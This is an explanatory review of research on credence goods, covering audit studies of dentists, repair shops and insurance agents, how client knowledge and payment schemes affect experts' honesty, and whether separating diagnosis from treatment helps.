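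The dentists also disagreed about which teeth to fill, naming at least 13 different ones between them. The patient did have two even slighter patches of decay and a harmless shadow under an old filling, but these hardly account for 13 teeth. If the dentists had only been treating early decay sooner than the guidelines recommend, they should mostly have picked the same teeth.

Gottschalk and colleagues varied two details of the visits. On half of them, the patient wore a good suit and an expensive watch and said he was a translator at a bank. On the other half, he wore cheap clothes and said he was a student on an internship. On half the visits of each kind, he also said he had sent his X-ray to a website where dentists give free advice and was waiting for a reply.

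| Dentists who recommended a filling | Ordinary visit | Second opinion on its way |
|---|---|---|
| Student in cheap clothes | 17 of 45 (38%) | 12 of 45 (27%) |
| Bank translator in a suit | 9 of 45 (20%) | 12 of 45 (27%) |

The prospect of a second opinion made no significant difference, even for the student. Dentists may have assumed that they could explain away a different answer from a website. Of the 90 dentists who heard about the website, 18 added unnecessary items to the bill for the check-up, compared with nine of the 90 who did not hear about it. Mentioning the website may therefore have slightly raised the patient's bill, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

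On ordinary visits, dentists recommended fillings to the student nearly twice as often as to the man in the suit. This is surprising, since the richer patient could more easily afford them. Dentists may sympathise more with people like themselves, hope for more business from a wealthy patient later, or assume that he is better informed. Gottschalk and colleagues couldn't determine which explanation was right. The difference was eight visits and disappeared when the patient mentioned the website, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it much.

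Less busy dentists also seem to have been more likely to recommend unnecessary treatment. Those who recommended a filling could offer an appointment within about six working days on average, compared with almost ten for the rest. Each extra day of waiting time was associated with a fall of about one percentage point in the chance of unnecessary treatment. A dentist with free time gives up no other work to do a filling, so he profits from any filling that brings in more than it costs him to do. Rasch and Waibel mention that Schneider found garages were also more likely to recommend repairs when they had spare capacity.

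Dentists who are still building up a practice may feel this pressure most. Among dentists with an informative website, 43 percent of those licensed more recently recommended a filling, compared with 15 percent of those who were longer established. The number of other dentists nearby had no significant effect, perhaps because some dentists in crowded areas are still fully booked.

But the researchers did not assign waiting times at random. Patients may avoid dentists who seem incompetent, and those dentists would have more free time and also misread X-rays more often. The four dentists who helped design the study considered the diagnosis almost effortless, but Gottschalk and colleagues accept that some of the 50 recommendations may have been honest mistakes. They add that mistakes alone wouldn't explain why the patient's clothes affected the recommendations.

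### Agents who tell clients what they want to hear

The worst results come from life insurance sales in India. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, sent undercover customers to insurance agents. The agents overwhelmingly recommended unsuitable policies that paid them high commissions. These policies were "strictly dominated", meaning that customers could have bought something better whatever their preferences. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that as few as 5 percent of recommendations were suitable.

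The agents also went along with what customers already believed, even when it was wrong. Customers who hear an expert confirm a mistaken idea will probably feel well advised. An agent who corrects them risks losing the sale.

Making agents disclose their commissions did not solve the problem. Anagol and colleagues report in a 2013 working paper that when a new rule required disclosure for one product, agents began recommending other products that also paid high commissions but were not covered by the rule.

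### How many experts cheat?

The rate of fraud in these experiments ranged from one in 22 German garages to almost every insurance agent in India. Many experts were honest even when they had little to fear. Taxi drivers in Athens charged 77 percent of foreigners the correct fare, although they would have kept every extra euro and were unlikely to see the passenger again. No Austrian shop made unnecessary repairs for a client who seemed to be paying for the work.

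Not every failure in an audit is cheating. Gottschalk and colleagues mention a large study in India that sent test patients with one of three illnesses to public and private clinics. It found that 70 percent of providers gave some unnecessary treatment. Many of the private providers had no medical qualifications, so at least some of them may have overtreated by mistake.

Audits avoid some of this confusion by using simple problems that any competent expert should recognise, but most real clients don't know whether their problem is simple. When symptoms are ambiguous, honest experts make more mistakes and dishonest ones have a better excuse, so mistakes and dishonesty could both be more common than the audits suggest. Researchers can't easily test ambiguous cases because they wouldn't know the right answer either.

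The undercover clients were also strangers to the experts. Schneider's regular customer only promised to come back, which may influence a mechanic less than ten years of actual visits. In Zurich, one man made all 180 visits, which kept the patient's teeth and manner the same, but dentists might have treated someone else differently. *The effect of priming on fraud*, a later study of taxis in Vienna, used 40 testers for 600 rides.

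A single visit to each expert also can't show whether a few of them cheat all the time or most of them cheat occasionally. Changing dentists can protect a patient if 28 percent of dentists always recommend needless fillings, but not if every dentist does so 28 percent of the time. Gottschalk and colleagues found one hint that some dentists are more honest than others. Swiss practices must display their price level, but only 39 percent did, and dentists at those practices were about 16 percentage points less likely to recommend a filling. The results on waiting times suggest that the same dentist may also be more honest in a busy month than in a quiet one.

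## Is a client who knows a little treated better?

Taxi drivers in Athens took longer detours with passengers who seemed new to the city, which suggests that experts may treat clients better the more the clients know. A common piece of consumer advice relies on this idea. Hyndman and Ozerturk (2008), in *Consumer Information in a Market for Expert Services*, quote a website that tells car owners to type their car's symptoms into a search engine before they go to a garage, because people who sound knowledgeable tend to get fairer estimates. The taxi result may not apply to these car owners, because they have only a guess about the fault, whereas a local passenger knows the way.

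### Guessing what is wrong with a laptop

In *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) tested whether a customer's guess about the fault helps in German computer repair shops. They bought 12 identical refurbished laptops and slightly loosened the memory modules, which can also happen when someone drops a laptop. The screen stayed black and the machine beeped. Websites that explain such beeps gave two likely causes, faulty memory modules or a faulty main board. Fixing the memory would cost roughly €50 and the main board roughly €200. In fact, the shop only had to open the laptop and push the modules back in.

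The researchers emailed each shop and varied the message at random. The person they then sent to drop off the laptop didn't know which message the shop had received.

| What the email said | Shops | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the cause or the cost | 24 | €38 |
| I think it's the memory modules (right) | 24 | €45 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than €50 | 23 | €47 |
| I think it's the main board (wrong) | 22 | €85 (€67 without one bill of €450) |
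| Go ahead if it costs less than €200 | 24 | €87 |

Guessing the fault correctly did not save the customer money, though with so few shops the true effect could be anything from a saving of about €12 to an increase of about €25. The shops did have room to charge less. They normally charged about €36 for a diagnosis, and pushing the modules back in takes no extra time, yet 42 percent of the shops that received no hint charged more than the diagnosis fee. A customer who blames the memory also leaves the shop free to claim that it had to replace a module.

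The wrong guess raised the average price by 76 percent, even without the €450 bill, and the €200 limit raised it by 129 percent. Shops that received either of these messages claimed to have done unrelated, unnecessary work in 10 of 46 cases, compared with 5 of 71 for the other messages. Honest extra work is an unlikely explanation, because when Kerschbamer and colleagues later surveyed 30 repair shops, 28 called the fault easy or very easy to diagnose, and 26 doubted that a wrong guess would add to the repair time.

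The message with the €200 limit contained no guess, so the shops can't have been reacting only to a customer's ignorance of computers. Both messages gave the shop reason to expect a customer prepared for a large bill. But most shops didn't simply charge up to the limit, and about a third of those given the €50 limit went over it.

A customer who has looked up the beeps can't tell which of the two causes is real. If she named each cause half the time, she would pay about €56 on average, compared with €38 if she said nothing.

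### Why bad news invites cheating

Economists had already predicted that some partly informed clients would do worse than uninformed ones. In the published version of their model, Hyndman and Ozerturk (2011) assume that before visiting the expert, some clients receive an imperfect signal of whether their problem is minor or serious. If the expert can see these signals, he cheats clients most often when the signal suggests a serious problem, least often when it suggests a minor one, and at a rate in between when they have no signal.

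The payoffs in an experiment by Schneider, Meub and Bizer (2016) illustrate why. Solving the problem is worth 10 to the client and the expensive treatment costs her 8, so accepting it leaves her with 2. If she refuses, she gets 4 if her problem was minor and 1.6 if it was serious. Accepting is therefore better on average only if more than five out of six expensive recommendations are genuine.

If 100 clients know only that they have an even chance of a serious problem, the expert must recommend the expensive treatment to the 50 who need it. He can also recommend it to 10 of the other 50 before the share of his recommendations that are genuine drops to five in six. Among 100 clients whose signal indicates an 80 percent chance, he can overtreat 16 of the 20 who have minor problems. Among 100 whose signal indicates a 20 percent chance, he can overtreat only 4 of the 80 who have minor problems.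 A client with a minor problem therefore has a 20 percent chance of a dishonest recommendation if she knows nothing more, 80 percent if she has had bad news and 5 percent if she has had good news.

If half the clients get each kind of news, the expert makes just as many dishonest recommendations as before, but the signals change which clients receive them.

Schneider and colleagues tested these predictions on 276 students, who played for eight rounds.

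| What the client knows | Predicted dishonesty | Observed dishonesty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 59% |
| Good news, which the expert can see | 5% | 31% |
| Bad news, which the expert can see | 80% | 80% |
| Good or bad news, which the expert can't see | 5% | 57% |

The experts cheated more than predicted in most cases but, as predicted, they targeted clients with bad news. Information also had a benefit that the model did not predict. Clients who knew nothing turned down about seven in ten expensive recommendations, and 70 percent of serious problems went untreated. When clients had signals that the expert could see, those with bad news usually accepted such recommendations, and the share of serious problems left untreated fell to 40 percent. Total earnings rose by 13 percent, although most of the gain went to the experts.

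Clients with bad news earned less than clients who knew nothing, but this comparison overstates the harm done by the signal, because clients with bad news more often had a serious problem, which is expensive to fix whatever anyone knows about it. In the model, a client with an 80 percent chance of a serious problem earns about 2.3 per round if nobody has signals and 2.1 if the expert can see her signal. The average client without a signal earns 3.2, so most of the difference comes from the higher chance of a serious problem.

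Bad news may do less harm if the client keeps it to herself. In the laboratory, experts who couldn't see clients' signals cheated about as often as when clients had no signals, so clients with bad news avoided the 80 percent rate. This protection might not last in a real market, because if everyone with good news mentioned it, experts would learn to take silence to mean bad news. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer also describe a 2012 model by the economist Kris De Jaegher in which the expert can't see the signal but has a strong incentive to overtreat. He stops trying to sell the expensive treatment to clients with good news and concentrates on those with bad news. The more reliable their bad news is, the more often he overtreats them.

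These results depend on how prices are set. Schneider and colleagues fixed them, but in Hyndman and Ozerturk's 2008 draft the expert set his own, and he never cheated when clients had signals about their problem. He raised the price of the expensive treatment to what the repair was worth to the client. At that price she would refuse if she had the slightest suspicion, so he had to be honest with every client, but she gained nothing from having a serious problem fixed. Cheating returned in the 2011 version, where clients differed in how much they valued the repair.

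### Doctors giving birth

At the other extreme, some clients know nearly as much as the expert. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) compared 3,286 doctors who had their first child in California between 1996 and 2005 with other mothers from families with at least one college degree. In most hospitals, obstetricians earned a few hundred dollars more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth. In those hospitals, the doctors were 2.1 percentage points less likely than the other mothers to have a caesarean, a reduction of about 7 percent. The whole difference came from caesareans that began as attempts at a vaginal birth, where the guidelines are vaguer and a patient has no time to get a second opinion.

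Doctors may also choose better hospitals, but this explained only about a fifth of the difference. Mothers who were doctors didn't seem to be taking more risks to avoid surgery, since they had fewer infections and serious tears than other mothers, and their babies had fewer injuries.

A stronger reason to think that knowledge mattered comes from hospitals owned by a health maintenance organisation, a type of insurer that pays most of its hospitals' doctors a salary. A caesarean costs such a hospital money. Mothers who were not doctors were almost 5 percentage points less likely to have one there than elsewhere, while mothers who were doctors had about the same rate in both places. In the insurer's hospitals, mothers who were doctors were more likely than other mothers to have a caesarean, which is the opposite of what we would expect if doctors simply disliked surgery.

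Obstetricians might also take extra care with a colleague, whatever she knows. Johnson and Rehavi checked this in Texas, where they could identify the specialty of 77 percent of the mothers who were doctors. Doctors in fields relevant to childbirth or surgery, such as obstetrics, paediatrics and anaesthesiology, were about 4 percentage points less likely than other mothers to have a caesarean. For doctors in other fields, who were also colleagues, the difference was only about 1 point, as it was for nurses.

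Frakes, Gruber and Jena were more sceptical about how much patients' knowledge matters. They looked at how often doctors, when they were patients, received low-value care, which patients tend to get too much of, and high-value care, which patients tend to get too little of. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, they concluded that patients' lack of information probably doesn't cause most of this overuse and underuse. They suggested that even patients who know almost everything relevant may defer to their doctor.

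The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Johnson and Rehavi's data, mothers who weren't doctors had a lower caesarean rate in the insurer's hospitals than elsewhere, and that gap was more than twice the gap between doctors and other mothers outside those hospitals. The women who chose the insurer's hospitals may have differed in other ways, though. A patient also has more reason to object to abdominal surgery than to a routine test she doesn't need. Larger estimates of the effect of a patient's knowledge rest on weaker comparisons. For example, Johnson and Rehavi mention a Swiss survey in which doctors were a third less likely than other people to report having had any of seven major operations.

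### Estate agents selling their own homes

An estate agent who sells her own house has no less-informed client to exploit. In *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, Levitt and Syverson (2008) found that agents' own houses sold for 3.7 percent more than clients' houses and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, after accounting for observable differences. NBER's summary of the research, *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*, gives a sample of 98,000 sales in suburban Chicago, about 3,300 of them of agents' own homes.

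The seller's agent typically keeps 1.5 percent of the sale price. If waiting raised the price of a $300,000 house by 3.7 percent, or $11,100, she would keep about $167 of the increase. She therefore gains by persuading the client to accept an early offer.

But an agent who sells her own house not only knows the market but also keeps almost the whole price. Han and Hong (2020) blame the commission structure for the difference. Levitt and Syverson have some evidence that knowledge matters too, since the difference was larger where agents had a greater information advantage. The two causes probably work together. Commissions give the agent a reason to recommend a quick sale, and the client knows too little to challenge the advice. The 3.7 percent therefore does not measure what a client would gain from knowledge alone.

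### How much honesty does knowledge buy?

In the Texas births, most of the gain appeared only when the patient was close to fully expert. Doctors in unrelated fields know far more medicine than most patients, yet they got only about a quarter of the reduction that doctors in relevant fields did. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a client may have to learn a great deal before the expert's advice improves much.

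Johnson and Rehavi's own model points the other way. It assumes that a patient either knows exactly whether she needs a caesarean or knows nothing, and that the obstetrician knows only the probability *p* that she is informed. The obstetrician earns extra money by recommending an unnecessary operation to an uninformed patient, but loses the patient's goodwill if she is informed. In the simplest version, the obstetrician lowers the threshold for operating by an amount proportional to (1 − *p*)/2*p*. That ratio falls from 4.5 to 1.5 as *p* rises from 10 to 25 percent, so a small increase in *p* removes two-thirds of the distortion.

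The model describes a different kind of partial knowledge from the laptop owner's. An obstetrician has a reason to be careful with any patient who might know the right answer. The repair shop knew from the email that the customer was only guessing. Experts may therefore be more careful with a client who has a small chance of knowing the right answer than with one who clearly has only a vague idea, though none of these experiments compared the two directly.

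The effect also depends on what the client knows about. The customer who suspected the main board made overselling easier, but clients who know something about the product the expert wants to sell can make it harder, even if they aren't experts themselves. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an audit in China in which pairs of patients visited the same doctor. The patient who showed some knowledge of antibiotics was less likely to be prescribed them. Indian insurance agents likewise gave better advice to customers who seemed to understand the policies.

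Knowing a little more can therefore get an overseer more honest advice, less honest advice or no change, depending on whether the knowledge makes an expensive recommendation harder or easier to believe. An overseer with only a hunch would do better to hear the expert's recommendation before mentioning the hunch, especially if it points to the expensive answer.

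## How does the way experts are paid change what they recommend?

Few patients can learn enough medicine to challenge an obstetrician, but whoever pays the obstetrician can change how the payment works. Most research on how payment affects experts' recommendations concerns doctors. Much of it looks for supplier-induced demand, which is treatment that providers give because they gain from it and that an informed patient would not choose. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer use the term as a synonym for overtreatment.

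### Why induced demand is hard to prove

If ten more surgeons move to a town and the number of operations rises, the surgeons may have talked patients into surgery, or they may sincerely believe in operating early. They may also have moved there because the population was ageing, or patients who had wanted an operation for years may have got an appointment. Hospital records would look much the same in each case. Iizuka (2001), in *Experts' Agency Problems*, criticised earlier research for relying on correlations of this kind without measuring what the doctors stood to gain.

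A change in fees gives better evidence if it comes from outside the practice, because it alters what a doctor gains from an operation while patients' illnesses, their wishes and medical opinion stay the same. However, in theory doctors could respond either way. A lower fee makes each operation less worthwhile, so a doctor may do fewer (the substitution effect). It also reduces the doctor's income, so he may do more to make up the loss (the income effect). Someone who already believes in induced demand can therefore explain either result.

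The economists Jonathan Gruber and Maria Owings tried to isolate the income effect. When Americans had fewer children, obstetricians lost income, and they could recover some of it by performing more caesareans, which paid better than vaginal births. Gruber and Owings found that a 10 percent fall in fertility went with a rise of 0.6 percentage points in the chance of a caesarean, or six more caesareans per 1,000 births. The effect is small, and the estimate doesn't account for mothers who asked for the operation.

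Evidence on the fees themselves has also weakened. Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, paid obstetricians a smaller extra fee for a caesarean than private insurers did. Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin (1999), in *Physician fees and procedure intensity*, estimated that this explained between half and three-quarters of the difference in caesarean rates between Medicaid and privately insured patients. NBER's *Lower Medicaid Fees Lead to Fewer Cesarean Births* suggests why the substitution effect would outweigh the income effect here: Medicaid patients make up a small part of most practices, so a lower fee has little effect on a doctor's income. But when *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery* repeated the analysis with the same data, much of the effect turned out to come from coincidental trends. The original analysis had also accidentally left out some births.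 In the corrected version, paying $1,000 more for a caesarean raised the caesarean rate by only about one percentage point.

### Redrawing the Medicare map

A change to Medicare, the US public insurance for people over 65, provides clearer evidence. Medicare adjusts its fees for local costs, and in 1997 it merged 210 payment areas into 89. Some doctors, mostly in rural areas, were then paid more for the same work, and others were paid less. *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* (Clemens and Gottlieb, 2014) found that on average a 2 percent rise in fees led doctors to provide 3 percent more care. The increase took several years. Doctors provided about as many services as before, but more intensive ones.

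Redrawing boundaries on a map does not change people's health, so medical need can't explain this result. Patients and their supplementary insurers paid about 16 percent of the bill, so higher fees made treatment slightly more expensive for them, which makes patients' wishes an unlikely explanation too. The extra care was also concentrated in treatments where doctors have the most discretion. Cataract surgery and colonoscopies responded strongly to fees, while dialysis and cancer procedures hardly responded.

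Still, the extra care may have done some good, since better pay can persuade doctors to offer useful treatments that were not worth their time before. Clemens and Gottlieb looked at patients with heart disease, who had much to gain from treatment. These patients received about 0.9 percent more care for each 1 percent rise in fees. The researchers found no significant effect on deaths, heart attacks or hospital stays, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

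How much a fee cut saves depends on whether doctors respond by providing more care or less. US officials had assumed that doctors would recover 30 to 50 percent of a fee cut by providing more care, so a 2 percent cut would reduce spending by 1 to 1.4 percent. If doctors instead provide 3 percent less care, as Clemens and Gottlieb's estimate implies, the same cut eventually reduces spending by about 5 percent.

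Doctors who sell the drugs they prescribe respond to profit margins in a similar way. Iizuka studied drugs for high blood pressure in Japan and estimated that removing the doctor's markup would reduce demand by up to 14 percent and spending by up to 21 percent. Spending would fall more than demand because doctors would also switch to cheaper drugs.

### One patient, four ways to pay

Fee-for-service pays doctors for each service, which encourages overtreatment. Capitation, a fixed sum per patient, rewards doctors for taking on patients and keeping their costs down, which encourages undertreatment. *How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour* (Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen, 2011) cites theoretical work in which capitation also encourages doctors to choose healthy patients. A salary rewards doctors for turning up, so they may put in too little effort. Pay for performance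 adds a bonus for reaching a target, which draws doctors' attention to whatever the target measures.

The numbers from an experiment in *Physicians' incentives, patients' characteristics, and quality of care* (Brosig-Koch, Groß and colleagues, 2025) show how these temptations differ for a single patient. The doctor can provide 0 to 10 services, and this patient needs 5. Five services give the patient a benefit of 10, and each service above or below 5 reduces the benefit by 1. Providing *q* services costs the doctor *q*²/10. The fee is 2 per service and the fixed sum is 10. The doctor earns the bonus of 3.6 by providing 4, 5 or 6 services. The experiment had no salary, so the salary column assumes a clinic that pays the doctor an average of 10 per patient and covers the costs itself.

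| Services | Patient's benefit | Doctor's profit: fees | Fixed sum | Salary | Fees and bonus | Fixed sum and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | **10** | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 10 | 10 | **12** |
| 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 6 | 9 | 8.4 | 6.4 | 10 | **12** | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | **10** | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A doctor who cares only about profit provides all 10 services when paid a fee for each, and none when paid a fixed sum. The patient loses half the possible benefit in both cases, but the insurer pays 20 in the first and 10 in the second.

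The salaried doctor earns 10 whatever he does. Like a mechanic with equal markups, he has no financial reason to give the wrong treatment, or to put effort into giving the right one. If providing services takes effort, he will tend to provide too few. He also gains nothing by seeing another patient, whereas a doctor paid a fixed sum per patient earns another 10. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues cite a Norwegian study consistent with this, in which primary care doctors paid by fee held more consultations than salaried doctors and referred fewer patients elsewhere.

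The bonus brings the selfish doctor closer to what the patient needs, but he is still off by one service. He provides 6 services, one too many, if he also gets fees, and 4, one too few, if he also gets a fixed sum, because those are the most profitable numbers that still earn the bonus. Adding the bonus to fees reduces what the insurer pays for the doctor from 20 to 15.6.

But the insurer can only offer this bonus if it knows roughly how many services the patient needs, and in a credence goods market the payer usually can't see this. If the insurer relies on the doctor to report how ill the patient is, the doctor may exaggerate or understate the illness to earn the bonus. Real performance schemes usually have to reward something easier to record, such as whether the doctor followed a guideline.

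Experts can also manipulate fixed sums that depend on past spending. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues describe a British scheme that gave family doctors a budget for their patients' care. Before joining, doctors increased their hospital-based activity, which raised their future budget. After joining, they cut back and kept the surplus.

Payers may also respond to the payment scheme. McNamara and Serna, in *Payment Contracts for Delivery Procedures*, found that hospitals were more likely to perform a caesarean when paid a fee for it than when paid a fixed sum. Insurers responded by steering patients towards the hospitals paid fixed sums.

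### Doctors in the laboratory

Real payment reforms often change several rules at once, and doctors may choose the scheme that suits them. In a laboratory, researchers can change the payment alone. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues had 42 medical students choose the number of services for 15 imaginary patients who needed 3, 5 or 7 services each. Twenty students earned a fee for each service, and 22 earned a fixed sum for each patient. To give the students a reason to care about the patients, the researchers converted the patients' benefits into donations to a charity that paid for cataract operations.

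The patients needed 5 services on average. The students provided 6.6 when they were paid a fee for each service and 4.4 when they were paid a fixed sum. Patients lost a similar share of the possible benefit on average under the two schemes, 10 and 13 percent, but different patients bore the loss.

| Services the patient needed | Benefit lost under fees | Benefit lost under a fixed sum |
|---|---|---|
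| 3 | 15% | 7% |
| 5 | 9% | 15% |
| 7 | 6% | 17% |

Only the difference for patients who needed 3 services was statistically significant. The pattern still makes sense, because a doctor who tends to provide too many services does the least harm to patients who need a lot of them.

Practising doctors behave in broadly the same way. Brosig-Koch, Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues (2016), in *Using artefactual field and lab experiments*, compared doctors with medical students and other students, and all three groups provided significantly more services when paid fees than when paid fixed sums. They list a 2014 experiment by the economist Ellen Green among others that agree. When paid fees, the doctors kept closer than the students to what patients needed, but not when paid fixed sums.

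The 2025 article adds the bonus from the worked example. Its 107 participants, 20 of them doctors, first made their choices without a bonus and then with one.

| | Average services | Average distance from the patient's need | Share of possible health benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | 6.7 | 1.8 | about 71% |
| Fees and bonus | 5.6 | 0.6 | about 90% |
| Fixed sum | 3.3 | 1.8 | about 71% |
| Fixed sum and bonus | 4.4 | 0.7 | about 90% |

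When payment was by fee, the bonus helped the patients who needed the least care, and when it was a fixed sum, the bonus helped those who needed the most. These patients had been treated worst under the basic scheme. But the experimenters knew exactly what each patient needed and adjusted the target accordingly, so the results show what a bonus can do when need is measured perfectly. Brosig-Koch and colleagues acknowledge that field studies of performance pay have had mixed results, with some improvement in a few clinical processes and no clear effect on patients' health.

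Such a bonus may also improve care less among practising doctors. In an experiment with a representative sample of German primary care doctors, Brosig-Koch, Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a bonus to a fixed sum raised the quality of care by about 7 percentage points (*A New Look at Physicians' Responses to Financial Incentives*, 2023). The size of the bonus made no significant difference, according to the version published in 2024. An insurer that wants better care may therefore get little from offering a larger bonus.

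### When weak incentives work best

The imaginary doctors had only one decision to make, and the bonus depended on it. Real doctors also listen to patients, think about odd symptoms and explain what the pills are for, and an insurer can measure very little of this. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed why paying people for the measurable part of such a job can lead them to do the job worse overall.

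Suppose an expert divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and the principal pays him *α* for each unit of measured performance. He works on the measured task until the pay for doing more is no longer worth the extra effort. He is also willing to do some of the unmeasured task without pay, because he enjoys it or cares about the client, but he stops when more would become a burden. Raising *α* leads him to put more effort into the measured task and, if the two tasks compete for his time or energy, less into the unmeasured one.

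Let *B*₁ be the value to the principal of a little more effort on the measured task, and *B*₂ the value of a little more on the unmeasured task. Let *k* be the amount of unmeasured effort that the principal loses for each extra unit of measured effort. Paying for measured performance is worthwhile only if

*B*₁ > *k* × *B*₂

A bonus for measured work is worthwhile only if the extra measured work is worth more than the unmeasured work it displaces. Suppose an extra hour of recorded check-ups is worth 60 to patients and an hour spent listening to them is worth 100. If each extra hour of check-ups takes 0.8 hours from listening, patients gain 60 and lose 80, so the insurer should not pay a bonus for check-ups. If it takes only 0.3 hours, they lose 30 and some bonus is worthwhile.

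The value of *k* comes from the expert's own costs. Write *C* for the total cost of his effort. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as he does more of it, and *C*₁₂ measures how much doing more of one adds to the burden of the other. Then *k* = *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂, and the best rate of pay is

*α* = (*B*₁ − *kB*₂) / (1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *kC*₁₂))

Here *r* is the expert's dislike of risk and *σ*² is the amount of luck in the measurement. More of either makes the denominator larger and the best incentive weaker, because the principal has to compensate the expert for an uncertain income. But only the numerator determines whether to offer any incentive, so even a perfectly accurate measure of check-ups would not justify a bonus in the first example.

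If *k* is negative, doing one task makes the other easier, so paying for one also produces more of the other. The result also depends on the expert being willing to do some unmeasured work unpaid. If he would never listen to patients unpaid, a bonus for check-ups can't reduce his listening, and the insurer might as well offer one. Weak incentives are therefore best suited to experts who already care about the work.

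A reform in the Canadian province of Quebec gives this reasoning some support. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues report that when some doctors there moved from fees to a basic wage plus lower fees, they provided fewer services but spent more time on each. We would expect this if high fees had been drawing doctors away from unmeasured care, although a longer appointment is not always better.

Bonuses may also weaken the motives that lead experts to make an effort they aren't paid for. In an earlier working paper on performance pay, Brosig-Koch, Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues (2016) found that bonuses increased the average benefit to patients but reduced participants' concern for them.

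### Overtreatment without greed

Concern for patients shows up in most of this evidence. None of the 42 medical students always chose the most profitable number of services, and on average they did so in only 8 percent of decisions. Six of them always chose what was best for the patient. A doctor who values each unit of the patient's benefit at 60 percent of a unit of his own profit would give the patient in the worked example 7 services if paid per service and 3 if paid a fixed sum, close to the averages of 6.7 and 3.3 in the 2025 article. Partial altruism would be enough to produce both the restraint in pursuing profit and the remaining departures from what is best for the patient.

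Iizuka's Japanese doctors also cared about their patients' money. He estimated that they would cost a non-elderly patient an extra 79 cents to earn another dollar themselves, so they gave slightly more weight to the patient's dollar than to their own. The published version, *Experts' agency problems* (Iizuka 2007), reached the same conclusion. Chen and Lakdawalla found that American doctors provided 0.6 to 1.1 percent more treatment when the price rose by 1 percent, depending on the patient's social position and share of the cost. In their model, altruistic doctors hold back when higher prices would hurt the patient.

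Doctors may not notice that money affects them. Johnson, whose research with Rehavi compared mothers who were doctors with other mothers, told the public radio station WRVO (2013) that she thought obstetricians were probably not conscious of how financial incentives seemed to affect their decisions. An obstetrician who sincerely believes that a caesarean is safer will not think a warning against fraud applies to them.

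Doctors can even overtreat out of kindness. Suppose a new drug costs $100 more than an old one and is worth $30 more to the patient, who pays only $10 of the extra cost. A doctor who wants the best for the patient will prescribe the new drug even if neither drug earns the doctor anything. This leaves the patient $20 better off and costs the insurer $90. *Overtreatment and benevolent provider moral hazard* (Lagarde and Blaauw, 2022) examines this motive among South African doctors. Lu's experiment in Chinese hospitals found no sign of it, since doctors wrote more expensive prescriptions for insured patients only when they stood to profit.

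Iizuka's estimates are more compatible with doctors acting out of kindness to their patients. Elderly patients in Japan paid a fixed amount per visit, however expensive their drugs were. Iizuka estimates that if they had paid for drugs on the same terms as younger patients, demand would have been 13 percent lower and spending 17 percent lower. The doctors may have been generous with the insurer's money, or the patients may have had less reason to object to expensive prescriptions.

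Removing the doctor's profit would not stop overtreatment of this kind. Making patients pay more might, but it can harm some of them. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues cite the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, a large American study in which patients who paid a larger share of their medical bills used less of every type of care. The average patient's health hardly suffered, but the health of poor people who were already ill got worse.

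## Does it help to separate the diagnosis from the treatment?

Payment rules are meant to make an expert honest about a treatment he also sells. In 1973, Darby and Karni discussed the more direct remedy of having one expert diagnose the problem and another fix it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the division between doctors and pharmacies as an example. A doctor who doesn't sell drugs earns no profit by prescribing more of them.

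The drawback, as Emons pointed out, is that the second expert may have to repeat some of the first one's work. A pharmacist can fill a prescription without examining the patient again, but Balafoutas and Kerschbamer expect separation in car repair and surgery to replace one inefficiency with another.

In the earlier example of the leaking cooler, an expert who gives every client the expensive treatment wastes 4 on each of the half who don't need it, or 2 per client on average. If bringing in a second expert adds more than 2 to the cost of each job, separation costs more than all the overtreatment it could prevent.

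### Paying for a careful diagnosis

An adviser who doesn't profit from the treatment may have no incentive to diagnose the problem correctly. If he receives the same fee whatever he finds, he can save effort by guessing. The economist Asher Wolinsky raised this objection to separating diagnosis from treatment in 1993. Equal markups have the same weakness when diagnosis takes effort.

*Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (Bester and Dahm, 2018) shows how a second expert can solve this problem. In the paper's model, the client can see which treatment she gets but not whether the expert examined her problem carefully. Even a careful diagnosis is sometimes wrong. If the cheap treatment fails, she can get the expensive one later, but only she knows whether it failed.

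Suppose the treatments cost 2 and 6 as before, solving the problem is worth 10 to the client, and costs and benefits count for half as much if they come after a delay. A careful diagnosis costs the expert 1 in effort and is right nine times in ten. Without any diagnosis, the average gain to everyone involved is 4 per client, whether all clients get the expensive treatment immediately or all try the cheap one first. With a careful diagnosis, the average gain is 4.6 after subtracting the expert's effort, so the diagnosis is worthwhile.

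But no contract with a single expert will get him to make that effort. Paying him less when the cheap treatment fails could make him careful, but the client could then get a discount by pretending that it had failed. To prevent this, her bill must not fall when she reports a failure, and then a careful diagnosis can earn the expert at most 0.6, which is less than the effort costs him.

With two experts, the client can pay the diagnostician less after a failure and give the difference to the repairer. Bester and Dahm's formulas allow these payments:

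| What happens | Diagnostician | Repairer | Client's total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive treatment | Receives 2 | Receives 6 | 8 |
| Cheap treatment, client reports success | Receives 6 | Receives 2 | 8 |
| Cheap treatment, client reports failure | Pays 2 | Receives 10 and must do the expensive treatment too | 8 |

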